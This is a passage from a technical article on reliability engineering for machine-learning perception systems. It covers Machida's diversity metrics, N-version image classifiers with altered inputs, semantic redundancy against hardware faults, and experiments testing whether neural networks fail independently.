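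To apply the method to the example above, suppose the pressure channel's software fails on 0.599 per cent of demands, but nobody knows which ones. The temperature channel consists of hardware, with the failure probabilities in the table. In the worst case, all the software failures fall within the rare 1 per cent of demands, where the temperature channel fails half the time. Hardware faults in the pressure channel aside, both channels then fail together on at most 0.00599 × 0.5 of demands, or about 0.3 per cent. This bound is slightly above the true figure of 0.25 per cent, whereas multiplying the two channels' overall failure rates gives 0.0036 per cent.

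The bound depends on sorting demands into the right types. Bishop and colleagues assume that all demands of one type are equally hard for a given channel, which is plausible if those demands all require the same pumps and valves to work. If some demands within a type are much harder than others for both channels, the calculated bound may be too low.

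## A formal definition of input diversity for machine learning

The two reactor channels differ in both software and measurements, so their joint failure rate does not show how much each difference contributes. Designers of a machine-learning system can separate the two by running one trained model on images from two cameras, or two models on one image. In 2019 Fumio Machida, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, proposed a measure for each kind of difference and worked out how they combine.

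Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* starts from N-version programming but points out that models learn from examples instead of following a specification, and that their outputs are very sensitive to the input. Other researchers had shown that a tiny change to an image can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. The reverse should also happen, so a slightly different image of the same red light may correct a model's mistake. Ammann and Knight had hoped for the same effect from re-expression, but here the second image can also come from a separate camera.

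### Overlapping errors

Let S be the set of inputs the system may receive, and let the error set E₁ be the inputs in S that model 1 gets wrong. The error rate of model 1 is f₁ = |E₁| / |S|, where |X| is the number of inputs in a set X. Model 2 has the error set E₂ and the error rate f₂, defined in the same way.

Machida measures model diversity by the *intersection of errors*, α, which is the overlap of the two error sets divided by the smaller set:

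α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|).

If model 1 misreads 200 of 1,000 images, model 2 misreads 300, and they share 100 of these errors, then α is 100/200, or 0.5. A low α means high model diversity. At α = 0 the models never misread the same image, and at α = 1 the less accurate model repeats every error of the more accurate one.

For input diversity Machida uses the *conjunction of errors*, β. Let x₁ be the left camera's image of a traffic light and x₂ the right camera's image of the same light. Then

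β = Pr[x₂ ∈ E₁ | x₁ ∈ E₁],

which is the probability that model 1 misreads the right image, given that it misread the left one. If it misreads the left image of 200 lights, and the right image of 80 of those, β is 0.4. A low β means high input diversity. Two identical images would give β = 1. If an error on one image made an error on the other no more likely, β would equal f₁. Machida expects it to lie between these values, because similar images tend to cause the same errors.

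Input diversity under this definition depends on the model as well as the cameras. Two images can differ in every pixel and still have a β of 1 if the model cannot recognise the light in either, and two images that look the same to a person can have a low β if the model is sensitive to small changes.

### Three ways to build a pair

*N-version Machine Learning System*, by Machida's research group, the Laboratory for System Dependability, illustrates the design choice with a car with two cameras and two models for reading traffic lights. In all three arrangements below, the pair fails only if both outputs are wrong. Model 1 is at least as accurate as model 2, so f₁ ≤ f₂.

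If both models receive the left image, the pair fails on images in both error sets. Since E₁ is the smaller set, the overlap contains α|E₁| images, and the failure probability is αf₁.

If model 1 processes both images, it misreads the left one with probability f₁ and, given that error, misreads the right one with probability β. The failure probability is therefore βf₁.

If model 1 processes the left image and model 2 the right image, the calculation has two cases. Suppose model 1 has misread the left image.

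- With probability β, the right image is one that model 1 would also misread. Model 2 misreads a share α of such images.
- With probability 1 − β, the right image is one that model 1 would read correctly. Such images make up 1 − f₁ of all images. Model 2's errors on them make up f₂ − αf₁ of all images, so it misreads a share (f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁) of them.

The failure probability is therefore

f₁ × [βα + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)].

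In Machida's numerical example, both models have an error rate of 0.2, so each has a reliability of 0.80 on its own. The table gives the results for α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, using Machida's abbreviations.

| Arrangement | Failure probability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one input (DMSI) | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One model, two inputs (SMDI) | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Two models, two inputs (DMDI) | 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125) = 0.055 | 0.945 |

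Independent failures would give a reliability of 0.96. Machida's paper ends its derivation with a shorter formula for two models and two inputs, f₁ × [(β − f₁)α + f₂], which gives a reliability of 0.94. This formula does not follow from the longer one. If the two cameras delivered identical images, β would be 1 and the arrangement would be equivalent to two models with one input, which fails with probability 0.10. The longer formula gives this value, but the shorter one gives 0.12.

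### When a second input helps

Suppose a car already runs two models on the left camera, and its designer wonders whether to connect model 2 to the right camera instead. The answer follows from the longer formula. After model 1 has misread the left image, model 2 misreads that same image with probability α. On the right image, its probability of error is a weighted average of α and (f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁), with weights β and 1 − β. The change therefore helps if β is below 1 and

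(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁) < α.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − f₁ gives f₂ − αf₁ < α − αf₁, which simplifies to α > f₂. The right camera lowers the failure probability by

f₁(1 − β)(α − f₂)/(1 − f₁),

or 0.045 in the example.

In this condition, α is model 2's error rate on the images that model 1 gets wrong, and f₂ is its error rate on all images. If α is larger, as it usually is, the two models tend to fail on the same images, and model 2 is less likely to fail if it is given a different image. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, compared a neural network with two older kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. The error rates were between 1 and 3 per cent, but α was between 0.58 and 0.75 for the three pairs, at least about 20 times f₂.

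At α = 0, however, two models that share one image never fail together, so their reliability is 1. Giving model 2 the right image lowers this reliability to 0.97 if β is still 0.4. Glare in the left image may cause model 1 to fail while a branch in the right image causes model 2 to fail, even though one of the models would have been correct if they had shared either image.

A designer with one model and two cameras must instead decide whether to add a second model. If both models have the same error rate f, the longer formula shows that the second model helps whenever α is below 1 and β is above f. A much weaker second model can make failure more likely. For example, adding a model that is wrong 40 per cent of the time raises the failure probability from 0.08 to 0.10 if α is 0.8 and the other values stay the same.

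Measurements by Machida (2022) are consistent with this account. He used two neural networks, LeNet and AlexNet, and two altered copies of each of 10,000 handwritten digits, one shifted left and one shifted right. The system answered only if both outputs agreed. When both networks received the same copy, it gave 49 or 67 wrong answers, depending on the copy. It gave 42 or 48 when a single network received both copies, and 25 or 26 when each network received a different copy.

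When Machida instead paired the original image with a slightly noisy one, the second input added almost nothing. LeNet misread 83 of the original digits and gave the same wrong answer on 79 of them when noise was added, so β was at least 0.95. Two networks gave 33 wrong answers when both received the original image, and still gave 33 when one of them received the noisy copy.

### Disagreements and other complications

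The reliability of 0.945 includes every case in which only one of the two models is right. But when two models disagree there is no majority, and the 2019 paper does not explain how the system would choose which output to use. The car could brake whenever either model classifies the light as red, but this would cause false alarms. Otherwise, the system has to treat a disagreement as a warning and give no answer. In the example, with two cameras, both models are right on 65.5 per cent of lights, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent, and they disagree on the remaining 29 per cent. With one shared camera, both are right on 70 per cent, both are wrong on 10 per cent, and they disagree on 20 per cent. The second camera nearly halves the joint failures but leaves the car without an answer more often. That may be acceptable for a car that can slow down and look again, but not for a system that has to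 act at once.

Comparing outputs also makes sense only if both inputs have the same correct answer. If the left camera points at the light for traffic going straight and the right camera points at the light for turning traffic, the models can disagree and both be right. The same can happen if the images are taken a moment apart and the light changes in between.

The calculation for two models and two inputs also assumes, less obviously, that model 2's chance of misreading the right image depends only on whether model 1 would misread that image, and not on model 1 having already misread the left one. Suppose low sun causes model 1 to misread the left image, and model 1 would only just manage to read the right one. Model 2 is then probably more likely to misread the right image than an ordinary image that model 1 can read. If its chance of error in such cases is 0.3 instead of 0.125, the reliability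 falls from 0.945 to 0.924.

The car also can't measure α or β while driving, because it has no correct labels to compare its outputs with. Machida (2021), in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System*, calls this a fundamental barrier to understanding how much reliability such systems gain. Engineers have to estimate both from labelled test images and assume that those images resemble what the car will encounter on the road.

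Even an accurate β can mislead, because it is an average over all of the model's errors. Suppose a model misreads 1,000 left images, 950 of them in ordinary weather and 50 in heavy hail. In ordinary weather it misreads 285 of the matching right images, so β is 0.3. In hail it misreads all 50, so β is 1. The overall β is 335/1,000, or about 0.34, even though the second camera gives no protection in hail. If the test set contained no hail, the engineers would measure 0.3 and have no sign of the problem. The difficulty function in the reactor models describes the same effect, that some situations are hard whichever camera the model uses.

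### The revised two-version model

Machida published a fuller model of two-version systems in 2023. According to the University of Tsukuba's announcement, *Theoretical Model for Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Systems*, the main result was that combining different machine learning models with different inputs is the most stable way to improve reliability under commonly assumed conditions. It also mentions the overhead of running a model several times as a remaining problem.

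In a conference talk, Machida (2025) revises the theory to remove some weaknesses of the 2019 version. The system now answers only when both versions agree, and reliability is the probability that it does not give a wrong answer. This settles what happens when the versions disagree, but a system that never answered would be perfectly reliable by this definition. Nagao and Machida still use the definition in their work on object detection, where discarded outputs count as safe. The failure formulas slightly overestimate the probability of failure under this rule, because the system withholds both answers when the two versions are wrong in different ways.

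The revised α is the probability that model 2 misreads an image given that model 1 does. Images that occur often therefore count for more than rare ones, and the value depends on which model's errors are taken as given. In the earlier example, where model 1 makes 200 errors, model 2 makes 300 and they share 100, α is 0.5 given model 1's errors and 0.33 given model 2's.

Each input also has its own error rate, but the 2019 formulas use the same error rate for both cameras. This matters if the second camera is poor. Suppose both models misread 20 per cent of left images and 50 per cent of right ones, α is 0.5 for the left camera and 0.7 for the right, and β is 0.7. Two models that share the left camera fail together on 10 per cent of lights. If model 2 moves to the right camera, the probability that it errs when model 1 does is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, so the pair fails on 11.6 per cent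 of lights. Making the inputs more diverse has made the system less reliable, even though α is above f₂ for both cameras.

The revised formula also now accounts for model 1's error on the left image in model 2's chance of misreading the right one. This requires two values of α, both measured in cases where model 1 misread the left image. One applies if model 1 would misread the right image too, and the other if it would not. These values are harder to estimate, so Machida returns to the simpler assumption to compare arrangements. In another talk, Machida (2025) uses that assumption to derive a rule for choosing among the arrangements. The best choice depends on the balance between α and β, and for realistic values it is usually two models with two inputs.

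### Three versions and a majority vote

A third version removes the problem of choosing between two outputs, but any two wrong versions can now defeat the vote. For three models with one input, Machida's second paper of 2019 gives the exact failure probability:

(|E₁ ∩ E₂| + |E₁ ∩ E₃| + |E₂ ∩ E₃| − 2|E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃|) / |S|.

The last term corrects for inputs that all three models get wrong, which the three pairwise overlaps count three times. The vote beats the best model only if the others outvote that model more often when it alone is wrong than when it alone is right. On the 10,000 handwritten digits, the vote corrected about 20 of the neural network's 109 errors but introduced about 104 new ones, for a total of 193. The classic formula for independent failures gives 15. Machida concluded that different models are mainly useful for detecting errors, because any disagreement shows that at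 least one output is wrong.

Wen and Machida (2022), in *Reliability Model and Analysis for Triple-model with Triple-input Machine Learning System*, extend the theory to three models that each receive their own input. They estimate the triple overlap from the pairs instead of measuring it. In effect, they assume that once model 1 has failed, the failures of models 2 and 3 are independent. For three models with one input, the estimated triple overlap is α₁₂ × α₁₃ × f₁, where the subscripts of α identify the two models. On the digits, this gives 55 images instead of the actual 66, which raises the predicted number of wrong votes from 193 to about 215.

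The next table applies their formulas to the earlier example, with an error rate of 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4 for every pair.

| What differs between versions | Reliability of two versions | Reliability of three versions with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Inputs only | 0.92 | 0.824 |
| Models and inputs | 0.945 | 0.865 |

With different models and one shared input, the vote is no better than a single model. If all pairs have the same α and all models have the same error rate, the vote is worse for any α between 0.5 and 1. Wen and Machida also found that such a vote can be less reliable than a single model. Different inputs reduce the overlap enough to make the vote worthwhile in this example.

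The two reliability columns are not directly comparable. Wen and Machida found that two models with two inputs are usually more reliable than three models with three inputs, and attributed this to the decision rule. Every disagreement between the two models counts as a success, while the three models must produce the right answer by vote. In the example, the vote is right on 86.5 per cent of inputs, while the two models agree on the right answer on only 65.5 per cent.

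In *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (2023), Wen and Machida compared the formulas with real classifiers on five sets of traffic-sign images, including Chinese, German, Turkish and Arabic signs. They used three neural networks and three forms of each image: the original, a noisy copy, and a copy rotated by five degrees. Three networks with three inputs could improve on single models. The predicted reliability was mostly within 0.017 of the observed value, except for one network with three inputs, the arrangement that relies on input diversity alone. Wen and Machida also tried five ways of estimating the triple overlap, and none was clearly better.

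With an error of 0.017, the formula can help a designer choose between arrangements that differ by several percentage points, but it is not accurate enough for a safety case. If it predicts that a system will fail on 2 per cent of signs, the true figure could be 0.3 or 3.7 per cent.

For some of the data sets, fewer than a few thousand images were enough for fairly good estimates of α and β. But β depends only on the images the model gets wrong. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent makes about 30 errors on 3,000 images, and if 12 of them recur on the second input, the 95 per cent confidence interval for β runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Measuring β separately for hail would require far more data. If hail appears in one image in 1,000 and the model misreads a tenth of those, collecting 30 such errors would take about 300,000 images.

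## One image classifier given altered copies of an image

A designer with a single camera and a single trained network can produce a second input by altering the image. This only takes an extra processing step before the network, which engineers can add even to a finished product. In the second of his 2019 papers, Machida tested how well this works. The method exploits a network's sensitivity to small changes, which can be extreme. In one study that Machida cites, changing one pixel made a network classify a red traffic light as green with over 90 per cent confidence.

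Machida trained a small neural network on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 others. The network classified four copies of each test image: the original, one shifted two pixels to the left, one rotated clockwise by 20 degrees, and one with random noise. He did the same with photographs of 62 types of Belgian traffic sign, using 4,591 for training and 2,520 for testing.

### Coverage and certainty

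Machida describes the results with two measures. *Coverage of errors* is the share of images that at least one version gets right, and *certainty of accurate prediction* is the share that all versions get right. Here each version is the same network applied to a different copy. If E₁ is the set of images whose first copy the network misreads, E₂ the set whose second copy it misreads, and so on, and S is the set of all test images, then

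coverage = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …| / |S|

certainty = 1 − |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …| / |S|.

The first formula counts the images that are in every error set, and the second counts those that are in at least one.

Suppose there are ten images. The network misclassifies the original of image 1, the shifted copies of images 2, 3 and 4, and the rotated copies of images 2, 3 and 5. No image is misclassified in all three versions, so coverage is 1. Five images are misclassified in at least one version, so certainty is 0.5. For the originals alone, both measures equal the network's accuracy, 0.9.

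Adding a version can never lower coverage or raise certainty. Even a version that guessed at random would probably raise coverage, because it would sometimes be right where the others were wrong. A rise in coverage is therefore weak evidence that a version is useful, unless certainty also stays high.

### Gains and losses from each alteration

The network misread 109 of the original digits. It misread all four copies of only 43 digits, so coverage rose from 0.9891 to 0.9957. But it also misread at least one altered copy of 864 digits whose originals it had read correctly, and certainty fell to 0.9027. The next table, calculated from Machida's totals, gives the results for each of the three alterations.

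| Copy added to the original | Digits misread in this copy | Misread in the original but right in this copy | Right in the original but misread in this copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 128 | 16 | 35 |
| Shifted | 393 | 39 | 323 |
| Rotated | 691 | 33 | 615 |

The noise was too weak to change much. Of the 109 original errors, 93 recurred in the noisy copy, which makes β about 0.85. The shift and the rotation corrected more errors than the noise did but caused far more new ones. The rotation corrected fewer errors than the shift and caused more new ones. It raised the number of misread sevens from 11 to 147 out of 1,028, but misread zeros only from 3 to 5 out of 980, perhaps because a zero looks much the same after a small turn.

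Re-expression can make an image classifier less accurate, a drawback it often lacks in conventional software. A program that handles every map correctly will also handle a rotated one. But a network trained only on unaltered digits may be less accurate on a rotated seven, even though the digit is still a seven. The alteration must be strong enough to move an image out of a failure region but weak enough that the network still correctly classifies the images it already gets right. In their 2023 experiments with traffic signs, Wen and Machida rotated the signs by only five degrees.

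### Altered copies, algorithms and architectures

Machida compared altered copies with two forms of model diversity. The first combined the neural network with two older types of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine. The second combined it with two neural networks of different architectures, one simpler and one with more layers. In both, all the models received the original images.

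| | Digits: coverage | Digits: certainty | Signs: coverage | Signs: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, original image | 0.9891 | 0.9891 | 0.9484 | 0.9484 |
| One network, four copies | 0.9957 | 0.9027 | 0.9655 | 0.6583 |
| Three algorithms | 0.9934 | 0.9561 | 0.9659 | 0.8091 |
| Three network architectures | 0.9971 | 0.9766 | 0.9746 | 0.8726 |

On the traffic signs, altered copies covered almost as many errors as different algorithms did (0.9655 against 0.9659, a difference of one photograph). But the network read all four copies correctly for only about two thirds of the signs. Different architectures had higher coverage and certainty in both data sets. The comparison is slightly uneven because the altered-copy system has four versions and the others have three, and an extra version tends to raise coverage and lower certainty. Altered copies still need the fewest resources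 of the three options, because they require no further training.

The averages also obscure how poorly altered copies worked for stop signs. The network misread three of the 45 stop signs in the test set, and it misread the same three in every altered copy, so coverage stayed at 0.9333. It misread 13 stop signs when they were shifted and 31 when they were rotated, and certainty fell from 0.9333 to 0.2889. Machida concluded that altered inputs are not a good option in such a case. The simpler network read all 45 correctly, although it made nearly twice as many errors as the first network on the whole set of signs. Three errors are too few to support a general conclusion about stop signs, but they suggest that some images lie so deep in one network's failure region that a modest alteration cannot move them out, while another network reads them correctly.

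### Why higher coverage need not improve a vote

Coverage measures how often at least one output is right, but the system still has to select that output. In the ten-image example, coverage is perfect, yet two of the three copies give wrong answers for each of images 2 and 3. A majority vote is therefore right on eight images, compared with nine for the network on the originals. With three versions, coverage exceeds the reliability of the vote by the share of images on which only one version is right.

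The vote among Machida's three algorithms shows the same effect on real data, although it used different models on the same input. The majority vote had an accuracy of 0.9807, below the coverage of 0.9934 and the neural network's accuracy of 0.9891. On 127 digits the right answer was in the minority, and it usually came from the neural network. Machida still sees a use for such a vote when nobody knows which model will be best, for instance in a new application.

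The three architectures did better. By Machida's counts, their majority vote would fail on 90 digits, compared with 109 for the first network alone and 89 for the network with more layers. Whether redundancy appears to help can therefore depend on which single network is the baseline.

Machida did not test a vote among altered copies, but its result for the stop signs can be calculated from his figures. The network misread 13 shifted signs and 31 rotated ones, but only 32 different signs in total, so it misread 12 in both forms (13 + 31 − 32). These 12 include the three it misread in the original. A vote among the original, shifted and rotated copies would therefore be right on 33 of the 45 signs, compared with 42 for the original alone. For the full data sets, the totals show only that the same vote would fail on at least 323 of the 2,520 traffic signs and 150 of the 10,000 digits, compared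 with 130 and 109 for the network on the originals.

The strong rotation is partly responsible. If the noisy copy replaces the rotated one, the vote on stop signs gives the same result as the original alone. The network misread the same three signs in both the original and the noisy copy, and these two form a majority for the right answer on the other 42.

Machida recommends using diverse versions mainly to detect errors, but this would also work badly on the stop signs. The network classified 29 signs correctly in the original image but misclassified at least one altered copy of each, so the system would raise 29 unnecessary alarms. It would detect the three real errors only if the network happened to give different wrong labels to different copies.

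In tests with more accurate models, a vote beat the best single model on one dataset but not on another. Afrin and Machida, in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, combined older types of network with a vision transformer, a newer type that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They again varied the models rather than the input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best trio scored 0.9867 and the transformer alone 0.9869. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the trio scored 0.9373 and the transformer 0.9175, so the vote removed about a quarter of the errors. One possible reason for the difference is that BiT, one of the older networks in the trio, made only about 1.5 times as many errors as the transformer on CIFAR-100, compared with about 2.5 times as many on CIFAR-10.

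Afrin and Machida also tried a system in which two faster models answer first and the transformer runs only if they disagree. This gave shorter response times than running all three on every image.

### Comparing meaning instead of bits

Redundant computers traditionally run the same program on the same input and treat any difference between their outputs, even a single bit, as an error. With altered copies of an image, this rule would raise an alarm almost every time. A network might detect the same car ahead in two copies, but with a confidence of 0.91 in the first and 0.88 in the second, and with the box around it a few pixels further left in the second.

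Caro, Brando and Abella (2024), in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, therefore propose comparing what the outputs mean, for instance whether the confidence exceeds a threshold. Each run of the network receives an image altered to change the calculations but not the expected meaning. They intend this *semantic diverse redundancy* to protect against both random hardware faults and model inaccuracies, using only software that can run on almost any computing platform.

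*GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), a tool published by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, runs two or three copies of YOLOv4, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image. It offers 17 alterations, including flips, small shifts and rotations, blurring, sharpening, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. The example settings are gentle, with a shift of five pixels and a rotation of 0.8 degrees, compared with Machida's 20 degrees. The tool also merges cars, trucks and other vehicles into one class, since the exact type often does not matter, so two runs that report a car and a truck in the same place count as agreeing.

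If an alteration moves objects within the image, the system has to reverse the movement in the output. A pedestrian on the left of the original appears on the right of a mirrored copy, so the system mirrors the pedestrian's bounding box back before it compares the results. *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this step using *metamorphic relations*, which are rules that connect several inputs with the outputs they should produce. In the paper's design, the system uses the same rule to generate the altered inputs and to check whether the outputs are consistent. It can also use the rule to recover the answer for the original input from the answer for an altered one. The paper evaluates the design by how much it would cost to build and to attack, so it does not show how many recognition errors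 the design would correct.

The Barcelona tool can merge the outputs by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. The following made-up cases show how the choice matters. Each of three runs assigns a confidence to one possible object, and the system reports the object if the merged result exceeds 0.5.

| Situation | Confidence in the three runs | Vote | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault erases a real car from one run | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | Reported | Reported (0.6) | Reported |
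| A fault creates a false car in one run | 0, 0, 0.9 | Not reported | Not reported (0.3) | Reported |
| The network recognises a pedestrian in only one copy | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | Not reported | Not reported (0.47) | Reported |

With the maximum rule, the system misses a pedestrian only if the network misses that pedestrian in every copy. Higher coverage therefore directly reduces the number of missed pedestrians, whereas under a vote it might not. However, the system also accepts a false detection from any copy. The same trade-off arises in a car that brakes whenever either of two models reports a red light. The maximum rule would not have helped with Machida's three stop signs, which the network misread in all four copies.

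### Hardware faults and model errors

Altered inputs have a clearer advantage against hardware faults than against errors of the model. If a fault corrupts one run, even identical copies of the image will reveal it, because the other runs are unaffected. But if a disturbance strikes all the runs at the same point in the calculation, identical runs will contain the same numbers at that point and could all produce the same wrong result, so comparing them would not reveal the error. With altered images the numbers differ, so the same fault will usually have different effects. The Barcelona tool can simulate both cases by corrupting a random operation in a random layer of the network, either in one run or in all of them.

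Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) found in *Hardware faults that matter* that a single bit stuck at 1 can make a network repeatedly detect objects that are not there throughout a sequence of images, with false boxes covering up to about 83 per cent of the image. Suppose such a fault always creates a false car on the left of the network's output. If one run uses a mirrored image, the tool moves that run's false car to the right when it mirrors the box back. The two runs then disagree, whereas two runs on the same image would agree on the false car. The maximum rule would report both false cars, so this protection requires a vote or an alarm on disagreement.

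Video provides different inputs without the need to alter any image. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* presents DiverseAV, a system that detects random hardware faults in self-driving cars with little overhead. It gives different sensor data to two redundant copies of the driving software. The copies should still reach similar decisions, because the meaning of the data changes little from one moment to the next. Shepherd, Martin and Morris made a similar proposal to give two versions readings from successive moments.

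A model error is harder to catch because it usually comes from the image or the training, and every run shares both. A network that has never learned to recognise a person lying on the road will probably also miss that person in a mirrored or slightly blurred copy. Alterations can help most in borderline cases, where the network's confidence is just below the threshold and a small change may push it above. The Barcelona group tested its method on everyday scenes from COCO and street scenes from KITTI. The network had been trained on a different data set than KITTI, so the KITTI images were somewhat unfamiliar to it, although cars on a street are a common subject.

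The group has continued this work within SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on AI for safety-critical systems. The project's publications, listed on CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, include a 2025 paper on altering images to defend against adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to fool the network. In October 2025, the project released a software library that combines altered images with a separate check for inputs unlike the training data (SAFEXPLAIN, 2025). That check could in principle flag an image that the network misreads the same way in every copy.

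Agreement between altered copies can also help engineers monitor a detector when they have no correct labels. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) run a detector on several altered views of each image and measure how well its boxes overlap. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are one pixel apart horizontally, they share 90 pixels and cover 110, so the overlap is 0.82. The detector's consistency score is the average of the best overlaps across pairs of views. In controlled experiments on two image collections, KITTI and Open Images, this score had over 90 per cent congruence with three established measures of detection quality that do require labels.

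This is good evidence that consistent detectors tend to be accurate, which helps in comparing detectors or noticing when one is getting worse. It is weaker evidence that a detector is right about any single image, because a detector that draws the same wrong box in every view is also consistent.

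## Handwritten digits seen from several directions: a test of independence

Separate sensors can differ more than altered copies of one image, because each records the scene separately. Developers of self-driving cars also hope that using separate sensors will make it practical to prove the cars are safe. If two perception systems fail independently, engineers can test each one to a modest standard and multiply the two failure rates. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated how much testing this would save and measured whether neural networks fail independently enough to allow it.

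### Testing with and without independence

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. It then gets through N trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Engineers who see no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, which requires N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

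Showing that a system fails less than once in 100 million trials (10⁻⁸) takes about 300 million trials. But if the system consists of two independent subsystems and fails only when both do, each subsystem can fail as often as once in 10,000 trials (10⁻⁴). Showing this takes about 30,000 trials of each subsystem, or 37,000 for 95 per cent confidence in both results together.

For cars the numbers are much larger. On German roads in 2019, people drove about 250 million kilometres for every death. From this figure, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that an automated car must be ten times safer, that its perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, and that one image every ten metres is enough. Even under these assumptions, the most lenient they consider, a direct test would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Two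 independent subsystems would reduce the number to 52 million images, and three to 1.5 million.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the failures, which is their covariance on a scale from −1 to 1. For two subsystems with the same failure rate p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.1, the second term is about 10⁻⁵, so the pair fails about a thousand times as often as two independent subsystems would. When failures are rare, ρ is almost exactly the probability that one subsystem fails given that the other has, so a correlation of 0.1 means that about one in ten of each subsystem's failures is shared. To return the pair's failure probability to 10⁻⁸, each subsystem would have to fail only once in ten million trials, and demonstrating that rate takes 30 million trials instead of 30,000.

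Measuring the correlation first does not solve the problem, as Littlewood and colleagues warned in the case of reactor channels. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for ρ and conclude that ruling out a harmful correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Developers therefore try to argue from the design that subsystems fail independently. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose having different engineers build the subsystems on different technologies, so that much smaller data sets are enough to validate them. The paper requires only approximate independence, meaning that the joint failure rate is at most a fixed multiple of the product of the separate rates. In the example above, that multiple would be 1,000.

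*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that overlapping sensors are not independent if the car merges their data into a single channel. It recommends separate channels, so that a car with mud on its camera could still drive safely on radar and lidar. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts lower test targets for redundant channels, but says the main threat to this argument is shared failures that the engineers have overlooked.

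### Two networks on the same images

Gottschalk and colleagues began with pairs of small neural networks that received identical images. One data set, EMNIST, contained 145,600 handwritten letters, of which 60,000 were used for training and 65,600 for testing. The other was CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test photographs. The standard network had two convolutional layers, which search an image for small patterns. The networks in a pair could differ in three ways: they learned from separate halves of the training data, one had a third convolutional layer, or their random starting values were drawn by different rules.

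The experiment ran all eight combinations ten times each, and the table shows four of them. The shares of digits that both networks misread follow from the published correlations and accuracies, assuming the two networks in a pair are equally accurate.

| What differs | Letters: correlation | Letters: one network wrong | Letters: both wrong | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: one network wrong | Photographs: both wrong |
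|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random values | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 28% | 22% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 28% | 23% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 34% | 26% |
| Data, architecture and starting rule | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 34% | 26% |

If their errors were independent, the two networks would jointly misread only about 1 per cent of the letters and 8 to 11 per cent of the photographs. Using a different architecture had almost no effect. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors but also made them less accurate, so they jointly misread as many letters as before and more photographs.

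That loss of accuracy is odd. According to the paper, every network learned from half of the data, so its accuracy should not depend on whether its partner received the same half. Perhaps the two halves differed in quality, or the pairs with shared data received more than the reported half. Either way, the lower correlation may partly reflect weaker networks.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that the remaining correlation may arise because some images are hard for every network. If this were the only cause, the correlation should vanish among images of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, as a rough measure of difficulty. In the most uncertain group, the correlation for the most diverse pairs fell to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs, still too high for the networks to count as independent.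 In the most certain groups, it was close to 1. When one network was confidently wrong about such an image, the other almost always was too, so neither uncertainty nor disagreement between the networks would have given a warning.

### Training networks to fail differently

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks together and penalised them for repeating each other's mistakes. If one network gives a wrong answer and the other assigns probability q to the same answer, the training adds a penalty of

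−λ log(1 − q),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with ordinary accuracy. Suppose one network reads a "q" as a "g". With λ = 1, the other network incurs a penalty of 0.1 if it gives "g" a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 if it gives "g" 0.9. The penalty discourages only the same wrong answer. If the other network reads the letter as an "a", it incurs almost no penalty, although the two have still failed together.

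A moderate penalty helped a little. With two networks and λ = 7.5, the correlation on the letters fell to about 0.5, and the coverage of errors appears to have risen from about 93.5 to almost 94.5 per cent. (The paper defines this accuracy in two ways, but the figures fit the coverage definition.) At λ = 200 the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91 to 72 per cent.

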